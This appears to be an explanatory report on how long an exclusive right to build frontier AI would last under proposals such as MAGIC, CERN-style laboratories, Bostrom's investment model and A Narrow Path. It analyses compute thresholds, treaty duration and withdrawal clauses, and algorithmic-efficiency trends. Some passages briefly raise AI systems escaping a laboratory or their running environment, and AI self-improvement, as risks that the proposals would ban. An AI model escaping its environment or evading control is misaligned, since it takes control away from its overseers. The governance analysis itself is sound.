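# How long exclusivity would last in proposals for international frontier AI development

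## What exclusivity means and the ways it can end

Frontier AI is the most capable AI at a given time. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, build nearly all of it today. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have published several plans to move the most advanced part of this work into one international body that governments would fund and supervise. Some of these plans would also give that body exclusivity, which means that everyone else would be banned from developing AI above a stated level. The body that holds this right is the exclusive project. The clearest example is in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposes MAGIC as the only institution in the world permitted to build advanced AI.

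Two American plans of 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans, would have given an international authority control of atomic energy, but neither took effect. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) compare the idea of an AI monopoly to those plans and expect it to meet some of the same obstacles.

A plan that grants an exclusive right for five years is very different from one that grants it permanently, even if the plans are otherwise identical. The reasons for wanting a single developer and the reasons for fearing one are both relevant to how long the right should last.

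### The case for a single developer

Most of the plans concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work people do, or superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Rendall and his co-authors argue that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. A developer that skips safety work therefore gets ahead, which puts pressure on its rivals to skip it too. A race also leaves less time for research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Even careful developers will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious can determine the outcome for everyone. If twenty laboratories each judge whether a system is safe to build, it could be built even if only one of them mistakenly decides that it is.

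A single developer would have no rivals, at least inside the agreement. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, lists "at least a short-term monopoly" among the features such a project should have. The main reason is that a monopoly would let the project pause during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce still better AI systems. According to the note, being able to pause then for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. The project could also delay or ban the more dangerous uses of AI. It could more easily protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft by anyone who wants to run the model themselves.

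It is less clear how much of this a merger would deliver. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examined a narrower case, in which western companies would combine their work and China would stay outside. Teams inside one project might still race each other. Regulation could calm a race between several companies, and competition helps safety in some ways, since rivals scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help with security, but it would attract more determined attacks, perhaps earlier. China might also speed up in response, though this objection weakens if China joins the agreement, as it would have to for a worldwide ban.

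### The cost: concentrated power

Competition limits what any one developer can do. The same 2024 note argues that with a single project, fewer outsiders would have both the technical skill and the motive to expose malpractice, and the project would be under less pressure to sell its best systems to the rest of the world. It would also be close to government, which would leave one fewer independent centre of power. The authors think all this raises the risk of a coup and, at the extreme, of permanent dictatorship. As safeguards, many companies could compete to sell access to the project's models, and its founders could restrict its right to make money or to lobby. But these safeguards are policies, and a powerful project could abandon them more easily than a company could escape its competitors. The authors' best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good, though they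 stress how unsure they are.

The 2026 note from Forethought, by contrast, tentatively favours an international project. It answers a different question, though, because its alternatives include an AGI project run by the United States government alone, and giving several governments a say would be a check on that power. Concentrated power is still one of its author's main hesitations when he compares the international project with well-regulated private development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns more bluntly that a shared international laboratory could be one of the most radical expansions of the power of international organisations in history, and that in the worst case an oppressive government could end up with the monopoly.

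OpenAI rejects the idea of a sole winner, arguing in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". It has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion. But it also wants evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and proof of safeguards before developers pass each capability threshold. A person can therefore accept limits on AI and still oppose exclusivity.

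Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first AGI project might become a de facto world government. The project's board would choose the principles that its AI follows, and would probably keep the final word on changing them. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project could gain an advantage so large that no state could resist it. It could still hand power back, but no one could force it to. The paper calls this scenario speculative, and it depends on how fast, how long and how concentrated the intelligence explosion is. If the scenario is right, a clause that ends exclusivity in year ten will protect other parties only if they can still enforce it by then. The paper favours an explicitly interim arrangement, partly because people will later know more about how to govern such a project.

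### A threshold, a ban and an exemption

Exclusivity requires a line between permitted and forbidden work. Most authors draw it using compute, the processing power that developers use to train or run AI models. The size of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A compute threshold is the total above which a rule restricts or forbids a run. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), compute is a popular measure because fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, developers can estimate it before they train a model, and outsiders may be able to verify it at the data centre.

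Suppose an agreement sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A hospital could train a scan-reading model with 10^22 FLOP without anyone's permission. A company could not do a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but the exclusive project could, because the agreement exempts it.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how states would enforce a ban on training above a threshold. They would gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, check that nobody uses the chips for forbidden training, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes the threshold easier to evade, and let other states verify all of these measures.

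Many existing thresholds are less strict than a ban. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 FLOP as a standard trigger for additional scrutiny, which a developer can pass and then proceed. That figure is meant to rise over time so that it catches only a few frontier systems. The threshold for a ban has to fall, because better algorithms reduce the computation that a given capability requires. The estimates that Barnett cites for this reduction range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 each year. Even at the low end, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^22 after five years, or 0.4% as much.

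Whoever has the authority to adjust the threshold can widen or narrow exclusivity without ending it. Raising the threshold tenfold, for example, would let outsiders do work previously reserved for the project. Enforcement may also fail before the legal term runs out. Barnett thinks that controlling AI development through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Limits on research could delay when that happens.

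### An exclusive project and a halt

A halt is a ban on advancing AI capability that exempts no developer. It needs more than a limit on the size of training runs because, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, better data and algorithms would keep improving models below that limit. Barnett finds that governments need largely the same infrastructure to halt AI development as to slow or steer it. A halt can therefore turn into exclusivity if its members create one exempt project and keep the existing limits on everyone else.

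A halt and exclusivity have different drawbacks, which grow the longer each lasts. A halt delays the benefits of better AI for everyone. Under exclusivity, the project keeps advancing while the ban holds everyone else near the threshold, so the gap between them can widen every year.

If the project trains a dangerous model, that model still exists when exclusivity ends, whereas an effective halt would have prevented it from existing. Training the model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and Barnett considers it prohibitively difficult to prove to other states that no copy remains.

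### Four endings that can come apart

First, the ban on outsiders can end. Exclusivity is over once others may train above the threshold, even if the international project keeps its staff and data centres and continues as one developer among several.

The project can also close if its members stop funding it or decide that it has finished its work. Closing it does not lift the ban. If the ban stays in force and nobody else receives the exemption, frontier AI development will halt, which the founders may never have intended.

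The project could widen access to its models without ending its exclusivity. It might at first keep a model to itself, later let approved users send it requests over the internet, and eventually publish the weights. Each step would let outsiders do more with the model, but none would permit them to train a bigger one. Published weights are hard to recall, however, so the project may be unable to reverse that last step.

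Finally, a single state's obligations can end when it withdraws, while the ban continues for the rest. A withdrawal clause permits this, usually after a period of notice. Under Article 70 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (English text in Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1987), a state no longer has to perform a treaty once its withdrawal takes effect, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Rights and obligations already created by carrying out the treaty remain. An agreement on exclusivity would need its own rule on whether a departing state may keep model weights it already holds.

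### Six treatments of duration

A plan can deal with the length of exclusivity in six ways. The clauses in the table are invented.

| Treatment | Meaning | Example clause |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | The ban ends on a set date unless the parties renew it (a sunset clause) | The ban on outside training ends on 1 January 2045 unless members vote to renew it. |
| Renegotiation deadline | The parties must agree new terms by a date; the old rule need not lapse if they miss it | Members shall agree new terms by 1 January 2040, and the ban stays in force until they do. |
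| End condition | A state of affairs must hold before the ban ends | The ban ends when the safety council certifies a reliable method of controlling such systems. |
| Phases | The restrictions change in a stated sequence | In phase one only the project may train above the threshold; in phase two licensed national laboratories may too. |
| Expressly indefinite | The text declares that the rule has no time limit | This agreement has unlimited duration. |
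| Unstated | The text gives no date, condition or review for the end, and does not call the rule permanent | Only the project may train models above the threshold. |

These treatments can overlap. A phase may end on a date or on a condition, and a plan may set a fixed term for the ban without specifying how long the project would last.

Fixed terms and renegotiation deadlines both set a date, but they favour opposite sides. Members who want exclusivity to end need only block the renewal under the fixed term in the table, whereas the renegotiation deadline lets members who profit from the existing terms keep them by not agreeing to new ones. An end condition sets no date. The council in the example might certify a method in two years or never, so its membership matters as much as the wording of the condition.

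### Why silence differs from permanence

Finke quotes the Vienna Convention's rules for treaties that don't say how they end. Under Article 54, the parties can end any treaty at any time if they all consent. Under Article 56, a single state has no right to leave a treaty that doesn't say how it ends, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 62 adds a narrow ground for leaving after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke suggests this might apply if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

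A signed treaty that omits the subject would therefore continue until every member agreed to end it, unless an exception applied. In practice, that is close to an indefinite term. Most of the plans, however, are papers and essays with no legal force. Their silence may mean that the monopoly was meant to be temporary, that its length was left to the negotiators, or that the question was never considered. Reading it as permanence would attribute to the plans a position they did not state.

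Even an agreement with no expiry date can end. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited US and Soviet missile defences, was explicitly of unlimited duration, but it also had a withdrawal clause, and the United States left in 2002.

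## MAGIC: a single permitted developer with no stated end

Hausenloy and colleagues published their proposal for MAGIC in October 2023, shortly before the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety. In the eight-page paper, they present MAGIC as one possible future and leave aside whether governments would agree to it and what laws would enforce it.

### One facility and a worldwide ban

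MAGIC would be a highly secure facility where AI experts from many countries would study advanced systems on computers cut off from the internet. Its members would create it by treaty and impose a moratorium on all training runs elsewhere above a set amount of computation. The proposal suggests a limit of 10^24 FLOP and expects most AI work, such as medical imaging and fraud detection, to continue as before. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the suggested limit would allow outsiders at most about 1% of the computation in those runs.

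Governments would first order cloud companies to block larger training runs, which should take little effort because the companies already track the size of the runs they host. Later, governments might keep a directory of AI chips, and they would restrict exports of chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to states that stayed outside the agreement or broke it.

In return, members would share the benefits. MAGIC could give scientific discoveries to every member, since they cost almost nothing to pass on. If its systems later automated much of the economy, members would divide the gains. Far fewer states would take part in the most advanced research, because wide access would weaken security. The proposal would also allow a coordinated network of fewer than ten laboratories instead of one site, so the exclusive right would belong to the organisation rather than to a single site.

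### What the paper says about time

The paper includes no draft treaty. It proposes no expiry date, scheduled review of the monopoly, procedure for dissolving MAGIC or right for members to withdraw, any of which could end exclusivity. The closest it comes to a review is a requirement to adjust the threshold as algorithms improve, but this affects where the ban begins, not how long it lasts. The paper gives no duration, though a few phrases hint at what was intended.

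The MAGIC proposal calls for chip controls to make the moratorium "sustainable in the long-term". It cites an estimate that in 2023 fewer than 100 actors in the world, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. It predicts that this number will grow as chips become cheaper and more powerful, and the controls are meant to keep the ban working despite that growth. "Long-term" rules out a stopgap of a few months, but it could mean ten years or a hundred.

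The abstract describes MAGIC as laying the groundwork for "long-term, safe regulation". That could mean that something more permanent would later replace MAGIC, though the paper never describes a successor. But the same sentence calls MAGIC a global governance regime, so it could equally be the start of the permanent system.

The conclusion gives the aim as "careful stewardship" and rejects absolute prohibition. In context, this means that MAGIC would be exempt from the ban, although the passage sounds more like a promise to reopen development than any other in the paper. The sentence before it contrasts the ban on unauthorised models with the progress that MAGIC itself would make.

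The proposal doesn't use either of its historical precedents as a guide to how long exclusivity should last. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to permanently phase out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which the proposal cites as a model for security, lasted from 1942 to 1946. The proposal also gives no time limit for the non-compete clauses that would stop departing scientists from joining similar projects. The text supports describing the monopoly as long, but not as permanent.

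### Stages that bind only MAGIC

The paper does set out an order of work, in which MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time. Its researchers would redesign them so that people could understand how they work and know the limits of what they can do. They would first aim for a model that matched existing ones and was provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly increase its capability. If they could not prove it safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

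MAGIC would begin with narrow scientific tools, such as extensions of AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and would check their results for danger before releasing them. It would move on to general-purpose systems only if its systems were safe enough. The proposal doesn't specify who would make that judgement.

These stages govern only what MAGIC does, so they don't phase out its exclusivity. The limit on outsiders never rises. In the final stage, member states might deploy general-purpose systems, but MAGIC would have built those systems, and the states' own companies and laboratories still could not train one.

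The same is true if the work fails. The paper does not provide for relaxing the moratorium if MAGIC stops building, so in practice development would halt until safety research produced a breakthrough. It acknowledges that such research could be slow.

### The falling threshold

The authors want MAGIC to lower its threshold as algorithms improve, so that outsiders can't reach new capabilities while staying below it. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year. To hold outsiders at the same capability, the threshold after t years must be:

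10^24 / r^t

If the threshold falls 3-fold each year, it is about 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years, a reduction by a factor of 3^5, or 243. If it falls 6-fold each year, it is about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP after five years, a reduction by a factor of 7,776.

The table converts these figures into hardware requirements, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second during training. A run at the original threshold would take 1,000 of these chips about a month.

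| Yearly reduction | Threshold after five years (FLOP) | Time for one chip to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.1 × 10^22 | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | 4.1 × 10^21 | 4 months |
| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10^20 | 4 days |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^19 | 7 hours |
| 50-fold | 3.2 × 10^15 | 8 seconds |

The forbidden capability is the same in every row of the table, but the ban covers more and more computing further down. At first it applies to a few dozen organisations, and it could eventually apply to anyone with a single chip.

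A falling threshold could also restrict work that MAGIC was meant to leave alone. A hospital that trains a scan-reading model with 10^22 FLOP uses a hundredth of the original threshold. If the threshold fell 3-fold each year, the same training run would exceed it after a little over four years, or after about two and a half years at 6-fold, unless the hospital could also use better algorithms to train with less computation. A rule based only on computation would treat this model the same as a general-purpose one. To leave medical imaging unaffected as promised, MAGIC would need an exception for narrow systems and a way to check who qualified.

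Estimates of the yearly reduction vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold, based on a 2024 study. The main statistical model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives 6-fold. That paper also compares individual models directly and finds reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but it describes this method as quite unreliable.

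The highest headline figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international halt. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a separate trend for each level of capability and takes a weighted average. The average is sensitive to the weights. The median trend in the same analysis is 16-fold a year, and its author's overall guess is 20-fold.

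Anson Ho reviewed this evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. His best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He calls the evidence shoddy. Companies often don't disclose how much computation they used, and models soon reach the top scores on the tests that researchers use to compare them.

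The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is lower. It combines four estimates into a yearly improvement of about 2.5-fold, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. But Tadepalli mainly measures the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance, whereas MAGIC's threshold applies to training, so his figure is only a rough guide to how fast the threshold must fall.

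Algorithmic progress might not continue at past rates under a moratorium. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that save more computation in larger training runs. One was the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer. In an example Epoch AI takes from the study, modern transformers needed 6.3 times less computation than LSTMs at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If much of the past progress depended on larger training runs, outsiders held below a cap would improve more slowly. However, the study extrapolates from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger, and a cap on computation would do little to stop gains from better data.

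MAGIC's own research could also speed up the decline. Its scientists might learn to get the same capability from smaller models, and outsiders could use that method if it leaked. The proposal therefore calls for MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with member states. It doesn't include limits on algorithmic research outside MAGIC below the threshold. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some such limits to restrain AI for more than a few months.

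The paper's threshold is now three years old. Holding outsiders to what 10^24 FLOP could achieve in October 2023 would now require a limit of about 4 × 10^22 FLOP if the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold each year, or 10^21 if it falls 10-fold. The paper accepts that a compute threshold may eventually become unworkable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper, which could end exclusivity even though the paper gives nobody the power to end it.

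### Why exempt anyone?

The case for a compute cap assumes that nobody yet knows how to build AGI safely. That would include MAGIC, and an AI system that escapes from an international laboratory is as dangerous as one that escapes from a company. Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because states will want to train above it for their own important projects if doing so is safe, and MAGIC shouldn't do so if it could be catastrophic. Governments may also find it easier to accept a limit that binds everyone than one that exempts a body they don't control.

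The paper has a partial answer. Safer designs may be less capable or less profitable than unsafe ones, a disadvantage the paper calls a "safety tax". A monopoly could accept this disadvantage because it would have no rivals to outpace. And because MAGIC would start with capabilities that already exist, its first experiments should add little new danger.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a policy paper written for the British summit, makes the exemption more clearly conditional. MAGIC could develop powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that doing so was safe.

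Much depends on how strictly MAGIC would apply that condition. Its researchers would help to assess the evidence, and a favourable verdict would let them continue their own work. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they lack substantial empirical evidence for safer designs, and Miotti writes that AI experts don't know how to demonstrate safety in the way he would require. Until someone learns how, a strict MAGIC would not go beyond existing capabilities, so the arrangement would be close to a halt. If MAGIC were lax, it would take the risk that justified the cap, though without pressure from rivals.

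### Miotti's later papers

In *Taking control*, Miotti includes a sample declaration for governments that describes MAGIC as a long-term solution. He proposes that the signatories meet at least once a year to discuss risks and possible changes to the threshold, but he doesn't ask them to consider whether the monopoly should continue. MAGIC itself would set and update the threshold, so it would decide how much its exclusive right covered.

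Miotti's companion draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), has clauses on review, withdrawal and lifting the compute threshold, of a kind that the MAGIC paper lacks. States would review the threshold one year after the treaty took effect and at least once a year after that. A state could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The treaty would also commit its members to negotiate the creation of an international agency, which could lift the threshold if it obtained compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

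This end condition is incomplete. "Lifted" could mean raised or removed. A separate paragraph bans human-level AI and superintelligence however much computation they require, and the draft has no procedure for ending that ban. A state could therefore be allowed to exceed the old threshold but still be forbidden to build the systems the agency had just found safe.

The draft's general obligations also exempt no developer. The agency would research how to control very powerful AI, but the text doesn't expressly let it train above the threshold. The condition would therefore end something closer to a halt than to MAGIC's monopoly. Neither paper specifies how many years either arrangement would last, although Miotti's later plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposes a delay of twenty years.

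## CERN-style projects: shared laboratories and the terms of their treaties

CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments set up in 1954 and still fund together. Supporters of shared AI development often take it as a model. The MAGIC paper draws on both CERN and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. "A CERN for AI" can mean a laboratory that several countries fund while companies and other governments carry on as before, or it can mean the only place in the world where anyone may develop frontier AI. The question of how long exclusivity would last applies only to the second kind, and most of the CERN-style proposals below are for the first.

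### What the proposals would build

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), a detailed blueprint written for the Brussels research organisation Centre for Future Generations, proposes that EU and EEA states run a laboratory for general-purpose AI with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The laboratory would fund outside researchers, keep the most sensitive work in-house, license its models to trusted companies and rent out spare computing capacity.

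The blueprint does not propose a ban on outside development. Much of its case for a European laboratory rests on the assumption that American companies will keep investing heavily. The laboratory's safety rules are meant to set an example for the rest of the field.

Its chapters on governance, membership, funding and law set no closing date or procedure for dissolving the laboratory. They estimate the cost of the first three years at €30–35 billion and call for long-term funding after that. They also propose a plan that would set capability thresholds in advance and specify how oversight should change when the laboratory's systems crossed them. Those changes might include stricter staff vetting or more centralised control, but would apply only inside the laboratory.

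Since this laboratory has no exclusive right, it doesn't need a rule for ending one. However long it operated, companies could still train whatever their own governments allowed, and closing it would not lift a restriction on anyone.

The same is true of the Centre for Future Generations' earlier report, *CERN for AI* by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, whose subtitle is "The EU's seat at the table". The centre has since suggested that RAISE, a European Commission scheme for AI in science, could become the research hub of such a laboratory. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article in Science|Business, the case for a pan-European research centre is that Europe shouldn't depend on AI developed elsewhere. That argument also assumes that others will keep developing AI.

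In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, more ambitiously proposes merging frontier AI efforts into a single highly secure, safe and transparent project. A merger would remove the rivals that joined it, but would not stop anyone from founding a new company later. To remain the only frontier project, it would need either a lead that nobody could close or a ban on newcomers, and only the ban would need a rule for when it ended.

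### The duration clauses of CERN and ITER

The founding treaties of the two laboratories are CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) and the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006). Their provisions on time are very different.

| | CERN Convention | ITER Agreement |
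|---|---|---|
| Term | None | "an initial duration of 35 years" (Article 24(1)) |
| Extension | Not needed | By unanimous vote, for at most 10 years in total (Article 24(3) and (4)) |
| Automatic end | When fewer than five member states remain (Article XIV) | When the term expires |
| Early end | "at any time by agreement between the Member States" (Article XIV) | By agreement of all parties, with time and money set aside for shutting down the reactor (Article 24(6)) |
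| Withdrawal | Notice possible once the convention has been in force for seven years (Article XII) | Notice possible after ten years in force, except for the host, Euratom (Article 26(1)) |

CERN began with a temporary agreement in February 1952 that set up a council to plan the laboratory. Its founders had to extend that agreement on 30 June 1953, the day before the permanent convention opened for signature. The convention took effect on 29 September 1954 and has no expiry date. Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's database of laws, still listed it as in force in April 2026.

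Petropoulos and colleagues recommend CERN as a model for stable funding because, they say, its members commit to financing it for at least seven years. This was true of the founders, but Article XII counts the seven years from the day the convention took effect, not from the day a state joins. The founders could first give notice in September 1961 and, because withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year, could not have left before the end of 1962. A state that joined now could give notice immediately and leave one to two years later, unless CERN's council had set a minimum period for the programmes the state took part in.

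The ITER Agreement has a fixed term of 35 years because the reactor has a planned life. The last five years, or fewer if the host state agrees, are for deactivating it. CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, expected the agreement to take effect in 2007, in which case the term would run until 2042. The members' council would have to appoint a committee by 2034 to study whether to extend the term, and decide by 2036. It could extend the term until 2052 at the latest, and may not use an extension to change the nature of the organisation's work or the way members share its costs. Going beyond these limits would require a treaty amendment ratified by every member.

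The ITER treaty expires on a set date unless every member votes to extend it, while CERN continues unless its members agree to dissolve it or nearly all of them leave. Chatham House, a London institute, counts 23 CERN member states, so 19 would have to withdraw to trigger automatic dissolution.

In an agreement on exclusive AI development, ITER's clause would favour a government that wanted to restart its own frontier programme, and CERN's would favour a government that benefited from the exclusive project. With either clause, the drafters would still have to say whether the ban on outsiders ended with the organisation.

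ITER's timetable would also fit AI badly. Its council must decide on an extension at least six years before the agreement expires, partly because the members need time to plan the shutdown. According to RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued for six years, the largest training run at expiry would be 5^6, or about 15,600, times larger than at the time of the decision. An exclusive project might grow more slowly without rivals, but its members would still be deciding about systems not yet built. Ending a ban doesn't require years of physical dismantling, so an AI agreement could schedule the decision much closer to expiry.

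Article 16 of the ITER Agreement covers what happens to the reactor after the organisation gives up control of it. France takes over the site, along with a fund to pay for decommissioning, and must still follow the treaty's rule that members use the technology only for peaceful purposes. A treaty for an exclusive AI project would need a similar rule for its model weights, one that still applies after the project no longer controls them. That rule would be harder to enforce, since a model is much easier to copy and hide than a reactor.

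### A lead that comes from cost

CERN's strong position in particle physics doesn't depend on a legal privilege. Chatham House describes its main function as providing "prohibitively expensive" research equipment, above all the Large Hadron Collider. A government would need money, engineers and many years to build a rival collider, but the CERN Convention would not forbid it.

Article II(7) of the convention requires CERN to cooperate with laboratories and institutes in its member states and, where its aims allow, to avoid duplicating their research. An exclusive AI project would reverse this arrangement by requiring other laboratories to stay out of its field.

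ITER also leaves room for independent work. Article 20(1) preserves members' right to use, for their own purposes, technology they develop outside the agreement. Members must also give one another irrevocable, royalty-free licences to inventions they make for the project, for use in publicly funded fusion research. A member's national programme can therefore benefit from ITER before the project closes.

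Neither treaty is a precedent for lifting a ban, because the parties never banned rival research. They had no reason to write a condition for permitting it, a vote on whether outsiders were ready or a procedure for checking them. If another country built a better collider, CERN would lose its lead without anyone amending its convention. Under an exclusive AI agreement, an outsider able to build a better system would still have no right to do so.

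The waiting periods before withdrawal mainly protect the partners' money, so they also differ in purpose from a term of exclusivity. A party that leaves ITER still owes its contribution to construction, and if it leaves while the reactor is operating, it must pay its share of decommissioning too. CERN's council can likewise set a minimum period of participation in a programme and a limit on spending during that period.

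A withdrawal clause copied from CERN would work differently in an exclusive AI agreement, because a state that left could regain the right to train models above the threshold. Leaving CERN ends a state's membership and vote but gives it no new right to do physics. A state's reason to leave an AI agreement might be strongest just when the exclusive project had shown that a dangerous capability was possible, when the other members would most want it to stay.

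Judging by the figures for Europe, a shared AI laboratory probably could not get far enough ahead through spending to make a ban unnecessary. Petropoulos and colleagues compare their proposed €30–35 billion over three years with the Stargate Project, a joint venture that announced in January 2025 that it would invest $100 billion in American data centres, though it had not yet secured the money. In the same month, Microsoft's chief executive said his company would spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year. RAND Europe reports that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, against roughly 75% in the United States, and that its models are six to twelve months behind those of the United States and China.

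A worldwide project would have more money and more chips, but it would face the same problem if large companies or countries stayed outside. Better algorithms would also erode a lead based on expensive hardware unless the project kept advancing. A CERN-style laboratory meant to be exclusive would need a ban on rival projects, which CERN has never had.

### Bostrom's comparison of models

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, with investors worldwide able to buy shares. He compares this with a Manhattan Project run by the United States, a CERN-style international laboratory, and a consortium like Intelsat, the satellite organisation in which member countries held shares.

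He considers whether AI companies would accept each model, who would pay for it, how quickly governments could set it up, and how widely it would spread influence and profits. He adds that secrecy would be a problem for the CERN model. Physicists at CERN can publish their results, but an international AGI project might have to stop its staff from taking code or model weights back to their own countries.

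Bostrom points out that creating a CERN or an Intelsat for AGI would not by itself eliminate competitors. He doubts that any currently feasible international project would be large enough to gain a commanding lead. Such a project would have a monopoly only if all capable states agreed to give up their own projects and ban frontier development by companies on their territory. He thinks it very questionable that the political will for this exists. If it did, he argues, states might be able to make a similar agreement in favour of a company, although they might give up their own projects more readily for a joint laboratory than for an American corporation.

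The ban is separate from the developer that benefits from it. States could attach a ten-year ban to an international laboratory, a company or a national project, and the type of developer wouldn't determine the number of years. Bostrom doesn't discuss how long the ban would last, and he doesn't compare the models by length of monopoly.

He intends his own model mainly for an "intermediate stage" between the present and full superintelligence, after which people may need to rethink governance with the help of superintelligent advisers. He doesn't set a date for the end of that stage or say who would declare it over. In one version, the United States would license a single company and make unlicensed projects illegal. This exclusivity would apply within one country, and he doesn't say how long the licence would last.

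Bostrom also examines how long governments keep their promises. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States agreed that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war, with no expiry date, unless both decided to end it. The United States nevertheless cut Britain off in 1946 through the McMahon Act, and Britain had to recreate the technology at great expense. Congress can override even a ratified treaty in American law by passing a later statute.

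A state that closed its own AI programme in return for a share in an exclusive project would run the same risk. If the host country cut off access after the project succeeded, the state would have given up years of research and received little for it. A clause ending exclusivity after twenty years would not help a partner that lost access in year three.

Bostrom thinks property rights may offer investors better protection, since the American constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property, including foreigners' property. But compensation has limits as a remedy. In one of his own examples, the United States violated a treaty by seizing the Black Hills from the Sioux Nation in 1876–77, and the Supreme Court did not rule the seizure illegal and award $100 million until 1980. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. Investors in an AI company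 might accept compensation, but a government that joined for security reasons would probably want continued access to the systems.

Strong property rights could also make exclusivity harder to end. Suppose investors bought shares in the only licensed AGI company at a price based on a permanent monopoly. If the government later licensed competitors, the shares would lose value, and the investors could claim that it had broken its promise to protect their property. The government could avoid much of this dispute by putting an expiry date in the licence before the company sold any shares, so that investors would pay only for a monopoly of that length.

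## A Narrow Path: a twenty-year delay in three phases

Hausenloy and colleagues would have made MAGIC the only permitted developer of advanced AI from the start. One of them, Andrea Miotti, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024 with colleagues at ControlAI, a non-profit he founded to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. *A Narrow Path* begins with restrictions on everyone and introduces an international laboratory, GUARD, only in the second of its three phases.

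ControlAI believes that nobody knows how to control superintelligence and that building it now would risk human extinction. It wants a response that would work for at least twenty years and leave the world stable, with countries coordinating instead of one country imposing its will on the rest.

### The three phases

Phase 0, called Safety, consists of laws and institutions that countries should adopt immediately. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists a licensing regime based on compute thresholds, bans on dangerous capabilities such as AI self-improvement, and a requirement that developers justify the safety of their systems. The plan would also ban systems that can escape the environment they run in. National regulators would enforce these rules and could stop a training run or revoke a licence.

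Phase 0 creates no exclusivity, because no developer is exempt and several companies could hold licences at once. It is also milder than a halt, since AI could keep improving within the limits. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti predicts that, at current rates, AI will automate most labour even without superintelligence, and that education and work will look completely different within five to ten years.

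Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions, because national restrictions could collapse if governments suspected their rivals of cheating or if a rogue group carried on in secret. The aim is an oversight system that survives these threats and, in Miotti's description, benefits every participant. This phase would include GUARD, a joint international project for alignment research, with a ban on competitors.

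Phase 2, Flourishing, is for developing the science that would let people build transformative AI and keep it under control. Miotti uses "transformative AI" to mean a tool powerful enough to deliver the economic growth and scientific progress that people hope for from AI, and he explicitly excludes superintelligence.

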